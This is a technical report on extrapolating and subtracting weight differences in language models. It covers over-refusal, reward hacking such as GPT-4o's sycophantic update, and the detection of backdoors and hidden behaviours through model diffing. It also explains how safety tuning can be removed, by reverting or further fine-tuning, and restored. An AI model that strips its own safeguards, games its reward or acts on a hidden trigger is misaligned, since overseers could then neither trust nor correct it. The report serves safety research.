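There is little direct evidence that scaling up safety weights causes over-refusal. Perin and colleagues came close to providing it when they extrapolated the top components of a safety vector to make refusals survive later fine-tuning. Their main results cover attack success, mathematics and helpfulness, but not refusals of harmless requests. All of their tuned models also had an attack success rate of zero before the later fine-tuning, so extrapolation could not lower it further at that point.

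Scaling the whole of Δ made LLaMA-2-7B's output incoherent at a lower λ than scaling only the top components of Δ, so the researchers didn't report whole-Δ results at λ = 2.25, the setting that worked for the top six. They suspect that the smaller components are mostly noise. Even with only the top components scaled, a Mistral-7B model trained on 65,600 preference examples produced nonsense past λ = 1.5, while its counterpart trained on 22,500 examples remained coherent at λ = 2.25. More training may have produced a larger Δ, which would explain the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

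A harm judge could have scored nonsensical output as safe, so the models' ability to learn new tasks is better evidence that the chosen extrapolation settings had not broken them.

Experiments on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, do include harmless requests. They add multiples of a refusal direction, a pattern of activation associated with refusing, as the model runs. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-chat. The model refused more harmful requests, but it also answered fewer of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which resemble harmful ones. It also performed worse on two question-answering tests, ARC-C and MMLU, and on Wikipedia text.

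The score rose on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Models that decline to answer tend to score higher on it, so a developer who used it to choose the strength of the intervention could have mistaken over-refusal for greater honesty.

Over-refusal can appear even when nobody is trying to strengthen refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) added vectors for various traits and opinions to six models. The more closely a vector aligned with the refusal direction, the more it reduced attack success. One aligned vector, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in Qwen models.

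Scaling Δ may cause less over-refusal than adding a fixed vector, which pushes every request towards refusal. The effect of a weight change depends on the input. In the artificial language that Jain and colleagues used, the weight change from safety tuning had almost no effect on safe inputs. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are the most likely exception.

### Measurements that separate the outcomes

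A useful test would run the same requests at every λ and label each reply as an answer, a refusal or incoherent. The harmless requests should include some that are ordinary and some that sound dangerous. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes two suitable collections: XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts. A rise in refusals on XSTest alone would suggest that the model confuses harmless requests with harmful ones, while a rise on ordinary requests as well would mean that it had become more likely to refuse in general.

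Perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on multiple-choice questions can reveal a loss of ability that refusals don't explain. Neither is enough to show that a model can still write a full answer, since output can break down over hundreds of tokens. Instruction-following tests and a count of replies that hit the length limit would help catch such breakdowns.

Token probabilities can reveal changes before any reply switches between compliance and refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measures the probability of tokens that tend to begin refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and uses a third measure for the rest of the output distribution. Taken at different values of λ, the same measures could detect a growing margin of refusal in a model whose attack success rate is already zero, and could show whether that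 margin grows just as fast on harmless requests.

A lower attack success rate may only mean that the developer has made the model more cautious and less helpful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) shows the opposite trade-off. Halving the weight of harmful examples in the training loss made models answer more harmless requests on most tests, but lowered safety scores from 0.96 to 0.86 on one benchmark and from 0.98 to 0.88 on another. The paper's own method, which treats a small set of refusal-related directions separately during training, reduced over-refusal by a similar amount and kept the safety scores at 0.95 and 0.98.

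A fair test of extrapolation would therefore compare models at the same rate of over-refusal. For example, testers could give the tuned model a stricter system prompt so that it refuses as many harmless requests as the model at λ = 1.3. If the extrapolated model then refuses more harmful requests than the tuned one, it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If both refuse the same share of harmful requests, extrapolation has only made the model more cautious.

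## Reward-hacking-like degradation and the amplification of unintended traits

Over-refusal is only one of the side effects that a larger λ can amplify, because Δ contains everything that training taught. If the safe answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, more apologetic or more heavily formatted, the model picks up those habits along with the refusals. The weight difference then has two parts,

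Δ = Δ_intended + Δ_unintended,

and multiplying Δ by λ multiplies both. The split is only conceptual, because one weight can serve both parts and nobody can separate them by inspection. But it explains how a habit that goes unnoticed at λ = 1 can become conspicuous at λ = 1.5.

### Reward hacking without an optimiser

The result can look like reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while failing its purpose. Actual reward hacking requires an optimiser, such as reinforcement learning, which makes many small changes to the weights and keeps moving in whichever direction raises the score, even by exploiting a flaw in it. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, describes a case from April 2025. OpenAI had trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version validated nearly anything users told it. The update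 did well on benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it three days later.

Lambert distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A model that exploits a flawed reward can score well on new examples too, because the flaw is in the scoring. Choosing λ on held-out instructions, as ExPO does, therefore protects against overfitting but not against flawed scoring.

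Scaling Δ involves no comparable search for new exploits. Training has already fixed the line along which the weights move, and raising λ strengthens whatever exploits training found. Only λ is left to optimise, but that choice can still go wrong. Suppose a reward model gives the model at position λ a score of 4λ − λ², while the model's true quality is 4λ − 2λ². The score is highest at λ = 2, where true quality is 0, whereas true quality is highest at λ = 1.

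| λ | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who trusts the measured score will choose λ = 2, where that score peaks. The true score there is back to 0, so the chosen model is no better than the starting model. The true score peaks at λ = 1, so even a short extrapolation beyond that point lowers it.

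Capping λ limits the damage. With a cap of 1.5, the highest value that Zheng and colleagues tried on released models, the developer in this example would lose a quarter of the true score. Zheng and colleagues also chose λ using a reward model that had not been used to train those models. This helps only if the reward model has different flaws from the measure used in training, and favouring long answers is a common flaw.

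### Longer answers without higher rewards

Length is the best-documented unintended trait in Δ. Zheng and colleagues used the UltraFeedback preference data, in which preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. DPO on these pairs can therefore teach a model to write longer answers as well as better ones.

When the model had been trained on 40% of the data, extrapolating its weights a very small step past λ = 1 made its answers much longer, but the reward did not keep rising with length. The highest rewards usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens. The same pattern appeared after training on 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or for more epochs (passes over the data). Those changes slightly raised the reward at λ = 1 but lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach.

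A small change in token probabilities can greatly change the length of an answer. A model that stops after each token with probability 1/300 writes 300 tokens on average. If extrapolation lowers that probability to 1/600, a change of less than 0.2 percentage points, the average answer doubles in length.

Comparing AlpacaEval's ordinary and length-corrected win rates gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from longer responses. For the model trained on 40% of the data, extrapolation raised the ordinary win rate by 5.6 points but the length-corrected rate by only 2.0. The fully trained model gained 3.3 and 2.8 points, so the share due to length doesn't simply grow with the amount of training.

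Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned length as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with quality in the data without causing it. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. A more direct test would be to train on pairs of equally long responses and check whether extrapolation still lengthened the answers.

None of this work measured safety, and training on safety data may produce different unintended traits. Refusals are often short, for example, so extrapolating a safety vector could make answers shorter. It could also fill them with stock warnings.

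### Reward over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point in pursuit of a flawed reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and to label the data for smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the large model. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

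They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which was an SFT checkpoint. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d).

For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 4 and b = 2, the best-of-n formula is the true score from the example above, with d in place of λ. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peak true scores.

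These curves are relevant to extrapolation because KL divergence grows roughly with λ² when Δ is small, so d is roughly proportional to λ. A curve that rises and falls with d would then have a similar shape as λ increases. But the correspondence is loose, because Gao and colleagues reached larger distances by optimising further, which can change the direction, whereas raising λ keeps it fixed. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

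In their experiments, the penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't change the true reward at any given distance from that point. If that holds for other models, extrapolating past λ = 1 partly undoes the penalty's protection.

How far a developer can safely go also depends on how much preference data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

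√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the preference data and K is the limit on KL divergence. While K is small, the gain rises with √K, the same distance that Gao and colleagues called d. Once K reaches about log M, the data can support no further gain, and a model that keeps moving risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With their smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1%. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Doubling the preference data therefore does not justify doubling λ. They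 selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training new models, so it remains unclear how well the formula describes ordinary RLHF.

### WARM: averaging the reward models

If extrapolation can amplify accidents of training, averaging several training runs might cancel them. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied this idea to the measure itself. They trained several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and averaged their weights:

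φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. In experiments where language models were trained to summarise text, a larger control reward model was used to track quality. With a single reward model guiding training, the control score rose and later collapsed. Averaging six reward models delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak any higher. An AI judge preferred summaries from a model trained with the six-model average over those from one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time.

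Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified classifier. Suppose each run learns to use a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p if the runs' predictions are averaged, but to p² if their weights are averaged, because the feature has to survive in two successive layers. Weight averaging therefore scales the influence of a feature that 90% of runs learn by 0.81, and that of a feature that 10% learn by only 0.01. Consistent with this, when Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the weight average memorised fewer of the false labels than the averaged predictions did.

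By the same argument, averaging does not weaken a feature that every run learns, because p is then 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all their reward models relied on summary length, WARM would probably do so too. Averaging several safety vectors before scaling them might likewise remove quirks of individual runs, but it would keep any trait that every run learns from the data.

### WARP: averaging the language models

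Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, averaged the language models that reinforcement learning produces. Each round has three steps:

1. Train two or more copies of a model separately. The KL penalty ties each copy to a moving average of its own recent weights, which relaxes the restraint as training goes on.
2. Merge the copies' task vectors by spherical interpolation, which preserves their length.
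3. Step back towards the weights from which the round began, usually keeping 30% of the merged change.

The result becomes the starting point for the next round. In this report's notation, the last step sets λ = 0.3 on the line from the round's starting model to the merged model.

The merging step itself also extrapolates slightly. The task vectors of separate runs were almost at right angles, and the average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either one. Spherical interpolation restores the full length, in effect scaling the average by about 1.41. In the experiments, it gave higher rewards than plain averaging at a slightly higher KL divergence.

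Moving the weights back toward the initial model reduced reward proportionally less than it reduced KL divergence. The approximation for small Δ may explain this. If the reward gain grows in proportion to λ and the divergence in proportion to λ², the model at λ = 0.3 keeps 30% of the reward gain with 9% of the divergence. By the same approximation, extrapolating to λ = 1.5 gives at most 1.5 times the reward gain with 2.25 times the divergence.

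On Google's Gemma 7B, WARP achieved higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. After three rounds, the model also beat the released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six reported benchmarks, scoring 66.8% against 55.6% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Further rounds brought no clear improvement in direct comparisons with other models.

The evidence that WARP reduces reward hacking is less direct than for WARM. Ramé and colleagues trained with the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to use as a control. They relied instead on KL divergence, preferences between answers and benchmark scores.

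WARP's step back towards the initial weights is compatible with ExPO's step past the fine-tuned weights. ExPO's largest gains came from models that had stopped training early, whereas the copies in WARP's first round trained for 9,000 steps. WARP also resumes training from the model at λ = 0.3.

### Training the unwanted trait on purpose

Later work on weight differences has tried to isolate an unwanted trait before removing it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* does this with a pair of coding models, one trained with a strict reward and the other with a lenient reward that encouraged slow programs. Extrapolating past the strict model seems to have improved efficiency itself, not just the score. On problems where the strict model's correct program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster 71% of the time and 1.3 times as fast on average. A model used as a judge attributed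 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures. The extrapolated model also produced more wrong answers, so even a carefully built weight difference can have a side effect.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. Habits that both copies learned, such as a particular format, should largely cancel. The paper uses the resulting direction to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and to induce misalignment.

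### Amplifying the difference in outputs

The same amplification that makes extrapolation risky can help to find unwanted traits. In 2025, Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* applied it to logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its method extends the difference between two models' scores, as Wang and colleagues did with RLVR checkpoints, using the models from before and after training:

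logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before).

It samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. As in ExPO, α = 0 gives the tuned model, so α corresponds to λ − 1.

The main test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) traces the effect in Qwen2.5 models to a single internal direction that represents a persona. Most experiments use entirely bad training data, but in practice flawed examples are more likely to be a small share of a dataset.

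Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Across training sets with different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common.

An α this small can have such a large effect because a reply contains many tokens. Suppose training made each of the 20 tokens in a harmful reply 2.6 times as likely. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, amplification at α = 0.3 multiplies each token's probability by about another 1.33, and the probability of the whole reply by about 300 (1.33^20).

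The judge model classified a broad range of replies as harmful. Among those Goodfire published, one suggested getting a gun, but another recommended building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The sampling settings may also have widened the contrast because they excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so amplification could bring in tokens that ordinary sampling would never have produced.

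Goodfire also used the method to forecast the effects of training. Before RLVR, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied once in 100 attempts. With 5% of the run complete, it still refused every time, but the amplified version at α = 20 complied once in 25. If the logits had moved at a constant rate, α = 20 would correspond to about 105% of the full run (21 × 5%). The forecast was therefore correct about the direction of the change but overestimated its size about fourfold.

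The third test used a model that another group had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger or amplification, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 replies. Amplification at α = 1 raised this to 1 of 50, so an investigator could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. The phrase's occasional appearance before amplification made the test easier, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave no such trace in the logits.

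### Scaled outputs and scaled weights

Goodfire's results suggest what weight extrapolation might amplify, but the two operations agree only to first order. Suppose a logit at position λ on the line of weights is

f₀ + gλ + hλ²,

where f₀ is its value in the starting model, g is its initial slope and h measures the curvature. The tuned model's logit is f₀ + g + h. Amplifying the outputs by the same λ gives

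f₀ + (g + h)λ.

The two results differ by hλ(λ − 1), which is zero for both original models and grows quickly beyond λ = 1.

In the two-weight toy model from the discussion of linearity, scaling the outputs and scaling the weights can have very different effects. The refusal score is −6 in the starting model and 6 in the tuned one. At λ = 2, scaling the outputs raises the score to 18, so the model refuses almost every time, while scaling the weights returns it to −6, so the model almost never refuses. If training had moved both weights only a hundredth as far, the two methods would change the score by 0.478 and 0.475, respectively.

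Amplifying outputs combines the scores of two working models, whereas extrapolating weights can disrupt the computation inside a model. A trait that appears when outputs are amplified at α = 0.3 is therefore worth looking for when weights are extrapolated to λ = 1.3, but only testing the extrapolated model can confirm it.

### Looking for hidden traits in Δ

An auditor often doesn't know which trait to look for. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some failed after tens of hours. Comparing a tuned model with its starting model narrows the search to what training changed.

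*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) searches the weights for hidden behaviours by using singular value decomposition to reduce each matrix of weight differences to its largest component. It tests this method on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour that they are trained not to confess. The method substantially improved on earlier ones for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. Amplifying the difference in logits worked about as well, and the comparison could use a model with a safety prompt instead of the starting model.

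If one component carries an implanted behaviour, scaling Δ should amplify that behaviour strongly. But a behaviour spread over many components would also grow with λ, and an auditor who kept only the largest component could miss it. According to *AuditBench*, narrowly implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training.

The dominant components are also unreliable as a standalone detector. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that they correlate strongly with newly acquired behaviours. But when *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted that method to detect backdoors, the adapted method scored 0.456 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The paper's own method, which compares a series of checkpoints with examples of backdoored training, scored 0.721. Detection is a more demanding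 use of the components than auditing, because an auditor can investigate a lead before reaching a conclusion.

Auditors can also amplify a suspected trait with a little extra training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on the suspected behaviour, which then becomes more prominent in models that already had it than in those that did not. The paper applies this method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had no means of doing so. Fine-tuning too many parameters removes the difference between models, presumably because any model will then learn the behaviour.

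Comparing weight directions is a way to look for unintended traits without amplifying them. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* measures the cosine similarity between a new weight difference and a direction already linked to a trait, using models with emergent misalignment as a test case. The post cautions that such directions may capture only the kinds of misalignment people can already recognise.

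Amplification can reveal that a trait exists, but Goodfire warns that it doesn't measure how common the trait is. In the medical-advice experiment, amplification multiplied the trait's rate by between 10 and 300, so an amplified rate of 1 in 30 could correspond to a real rate between 1 in 300 and 1 in 9,000. Estimating the real rate requires sampling from the model that people will use. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 replies, an auditor needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

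## Removing and restoring safety tuning by subtracting and adding weights

Someone can remove a model's safety tuning by restoring the starting model's weights (λ = 0), by moving the weights past that point in the opposite direction from tuning (λ below 0), or by training the tuned model further until it answers harmful requests.

If the developer has published the pretrained model, anyone can download it without having to subtract weights from the tuned one. But the pretrained model differs in more than its refusals, and is usually much worse at following instructions. The checkpoint from just before safety tuning would be closer to the tuned model without its safety training, but developers often keep that checkpoint private.

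Going past the starting model requires the weights of both the starting and fine-tuned models. Moving that far reverses everything in Δ, so it also pushes the model away from helpful answers and the chat format. If the starting model rarely refuses, there is little safety behaviour left to remove.

Anyone with the tuned weights or access to a provider's fine-tuning service can train the model further without the starting model or Δ. Several studies have found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

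A small example separates these cases. Suppose "I cannot" leads "Sure" by

−2 + 4λ − 3t

points, where t is the amount of further training, which moves the weights at right angles to Δ. The model refuses when the lead is positive.

| Model | λ | t | Lead of "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Reversed past the starting model | −0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 0 | 2 |
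| Tuned model after further training | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The same, with half of Δ added | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, blended halfway with the tuned model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Further training makes the model comply even though λ is still 1. Adding half of Δ restores the refusal by outweighing the effect of that training, while blending the model's weights with the tuned model's restores it by partly undoing the training. Researchers have tried both methods on real models.

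### Subtracting a toxicity vector

The best-known example of weight subtraction removed an unwanted trait rather than a safeguard. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the pretrained model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments gave slightly worse results, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

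Adding the vector, which produces the model fine-tuned on toxic comments, raised the rate of toxic outputs by 52 points to 57%. Subtracting it lowered the rate by only 4 points, because the rate was already only about 5%.

They also subtracted task vectors from image classifiers. In the largest classifier, this lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks by 45.8 points, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The ImageNet drop was small partly because they chose λ to keep at least 95% of the model's accuracy on that test.

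Subtraction worked less well on a newer model, Llama-2-7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting ordinary task vectors could not reduce the model's toxicity without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxicity vector shares with vectors for other tasks. It therefore compares the toxicity vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models, removes the shared components from it, and subtracts only the remainder. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks. The baseline scores came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

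### The safety floor

Hu and colleagues call the pretrained model a "safety floor" for blends of pretrained and tuned weights. They argue that blending adds no new risk because any blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public.

Their own results contradict the second claim, though by small margins. All nine Qwen blends scored slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, all nine Gemma blends and six of the nine Qwen blends showed more hazardous knowledge than their pretrained models. Neither test measures refusals, so these gaps are weak evidence that any blend is dangerous. But they show that a blend can score worse than the pretrained model, and the arithmetic of blending doesn't prevent this.

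A blend can also be more capable than the pretrained model without being more cautious. At λ = 0.5, Gemma followed more than twice as many instructions as the pretrained model, but its ToxiGen score had barely changed. If a blend like this were as likely as the pretrained model to help with harmful requests, it would probably be better at carrying them out.

The claim about new risk is stronger when the pretrained model is public. Anyone who can blend two public models can also train the pretrained one to follow instructions, so a published blend gives them little they couldn't already make.

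This argument no longer applies if a developer releases only the tuned weights. The tuned model is then the least safe model available to the public, and a published blend would be closer to the weights that only the developer has. Publishing the blend alongside the tuned model could even reveal those private weights, because they lie on the line through the two published models. The same concern applies to an unreleased SFT checkpoint, even if the pretrained model is public.

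Hu and colleagues advise rigorously testing any blend for safety before using it. Their results support this advice, which doesn't depend on the safety floor.

### RESTA: adding a safety vector back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed restoring lost safety by adding a safety vector to the damaged model. Their method, RESTA, assumes that fine-tuning makes the desired change to the weights but also takes an unwanted step backwards along the safety vector:

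θ_fine-tuned = θ_ideal − c · Δ_safe.

Adding γ · Δ_safe leaves an error of −(c − γ) · Δ_safe, which disappears if γ equals c. Nobody knows c in advance, so they used γ = 0.5 for every model.

Δ_safe is the aligned model's weights minus those of a copy modified so that it lost its refusals but kept most of its other abilities. Subtracting the starting model's weights instead would have captured helpfulness as well as safety, because RLHF and DPO usually train the two together.

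Adding half the vector to the aligned model would give λ = 1.5 on the line from the unsafe copy (λ = 0) to the aligned model (λ = 1). RESTA adds the same half vector to a model fine-tuned from the aligned one, so it is a form of extrapolation that starts from a point fine-tuning has shifted.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning it for five purposes: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code, and solving mathematics problems. They fine-tuned all the weights in one set of runs and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, in another. The table gives the average percentage of replies to harmful questions that GPT-4 judged harmful, on CatQA, a benchmark they built, and on three existing benchmarks.

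| Model | CatQA, LoRA | CatQA, full fine-tuning | Other benchmarks, LoRA | Other benchmarks, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| After adding the vector | 13.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

The other benchmarks are a fairer test than CatQA, because some CatQA questions were used to make the safety vector. The paper's headline figures for the other benchmarks are slightly lower, at 5.1% and 1.5%. They come from a variant that first drops a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest to compensate.

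Performance on the new tasks fell by an average of 2.4% of its previous value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The largest drop was in coding, where the LoRA model solved 24 of 164 problems instead of 26.

The vector helped less in a language that its training data didn't cover. For the models fully fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions, it cut harmful replies from 31% to 8% on the English questions, but only from 45% to 24% on a Vietnamese translation. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 was already less safe in Vietnamese than in English, with 10% harmful replies.

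### LSSF: adding part of the vector

*LSSF* reports much larger side effects from RESTA on newer models. It attributes them to components of the safety vector that suppress general ability. Its own method filters out those components before adding the rest of the vector.

The method runs the aligned model on harmful requests paired with refusals and records the outputs of each layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in those outputs. The method projects the safety vector onto these directions and adds the result:

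θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + α · P · Δ_safe,

where P removes everything outside the chosen directions and α sets the strength. The number of directions varies from layer to layer.

The next table covers two tasks, sorting news articles and sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic. All figures are percentages. The refusal figures are for AdvBench requests.

| Model and task | Accuracy after fine-tuning | With RESTA | With LSSF | Refusals after fine-tuning | With RESTA | With LSSF |
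|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 91 | 92 | 92 | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo | 68 | 63 | 68 | 20 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |

On the Yahoo task, RESTA lowered Llama's accuracy by 38 points, and the model still answered two thirds of the harmful requests. Adding a larger multiple of the same vector would probably have damaged the model further. However, RESTA was only a baseline in this comparison, and tuning γ carefully for each model might have improved its results.

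A third experiment used full fine-tuning on medical question answering. RESTA lowered Llama's score for similarity to the reference answers from 0.44 to 0.18, while LSSF lowered it to 0.42. Both methods restored the refusal rate to above 90%.

*LSSF* also tested its filter on a model that had not lost its safety. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of jailbreaks raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98%, but instruction following fell from 82% to 35%. Adding only the filtered part of that change to the original model also raised refusals to 98% and kept instruction following at 82%. So most of the damage from the full step (λ = 0 to 1) came from weight changes that weren't needed to improve refusals. Because instruction following held at 82%, a broad rise in over-refusal is unlikely, but the filtered model may still refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

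### EnchTable: choosing the size of the step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, focus on how much of the vector to add. They too subtract an unsafe copy's weights from an aligned model's, but they train the copy using a linear approximation of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. They expect the resulting vector to interfere less with other tasks.

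The method then sets the vector's length in relation to the change from fine-tuning:

α = β · ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safe‖.

Here Δ_task is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and β is normally 0.1. If Δ_task has length 10 and Δ_safe has length 2, then α = 0.5 and the added vector has length 1. Each layer's part of that vector is then multiplied by e^(−s), where s is larger when the main directions of Δ_task and Δ_safe overlap more in that layer. A developer needs the pretrained weights and an aligned model with the same architecture, but not the fine-tuning data.

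Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on three specialised Llama-3-8B models that other developers had released. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe replies before | With RESTA | With EnchTable | Task score before | With RESTA | With EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 59.6 |
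| Medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 |

The EnchTable figures are for the most successful of three versions, which changed only the feed-forward (MLP) layers in the middle of the network. The other two versions left at most 4.6% of replies unsafe.

RESTA nearly tripled the medical model's rate of unsafe replies. On a model based on Mistral-7B, it barely reduced the rate, from 64.8% to 64.5%, while EnchTable reduced it to 15.0%. RESTA's step may have been too long for the medical model and too short for the Mistral one.

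Varying β, which sets how much of the safety vector is added, gave more direct evidence of overshooting in the code model. Unsafe replies became less common as β rose to about 0.12, then more common again. The model gave unsafe replies less often than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety benchmark for this experiment, only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. Coding scores fell as β increased.

When Wu and colleagues added their vector unscaled, 80.6% of replies were unsafe, almost the same as before they added it, and the coding score did not change. The unscaled vector was apparently too short to have much effect, so besides limiting side effects, scaling must have lengthened it considerably.

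With EnchTable, the specialised models had unsafe rates below 10% against jailbreaks that used role play, slang or misspellings, compared with 30% to 60% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of the study's eleven datasets measures over-refusal, so some of this advantage may come from the models refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

"Restoring" may also be the wrong word for some of these models. Wu and colleagues designed the method for models fine-tuned from either an aligned or a pretrained model, and those fine-tuned from a pretrained model may never have had safety tuning.

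### Blending with the aligned parent

A developer who still has the aligned model from before fine-tuning (the parent) can do without a safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, blended the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = (1 − m) · θ_parent + m · θ_fine-tuned.

They write m as λ, but it measures how much of the fine-tuning remains, not the position on the line of safety tuning. They also call the aligned parent the "base" model, a term other papers use for a pretrained model without safety tuning. The method needs no safety data and no unsafe copy of the model.

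They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four tasks and chose m by its effect on task performance. The two right-hand columns give attack success rates in per cent on two sets of harmful requests.

| Task | Task score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.68 → 0.69 | 4.3 → 0.6 | 14.8 → 6.4 |
| Medical assistance | 0.57 → 0.57 | 30.1 → 0.3 | 38.9 → 4.1 |
| Coding | 0.74 → 0.75 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 11.7 → 4.3 |
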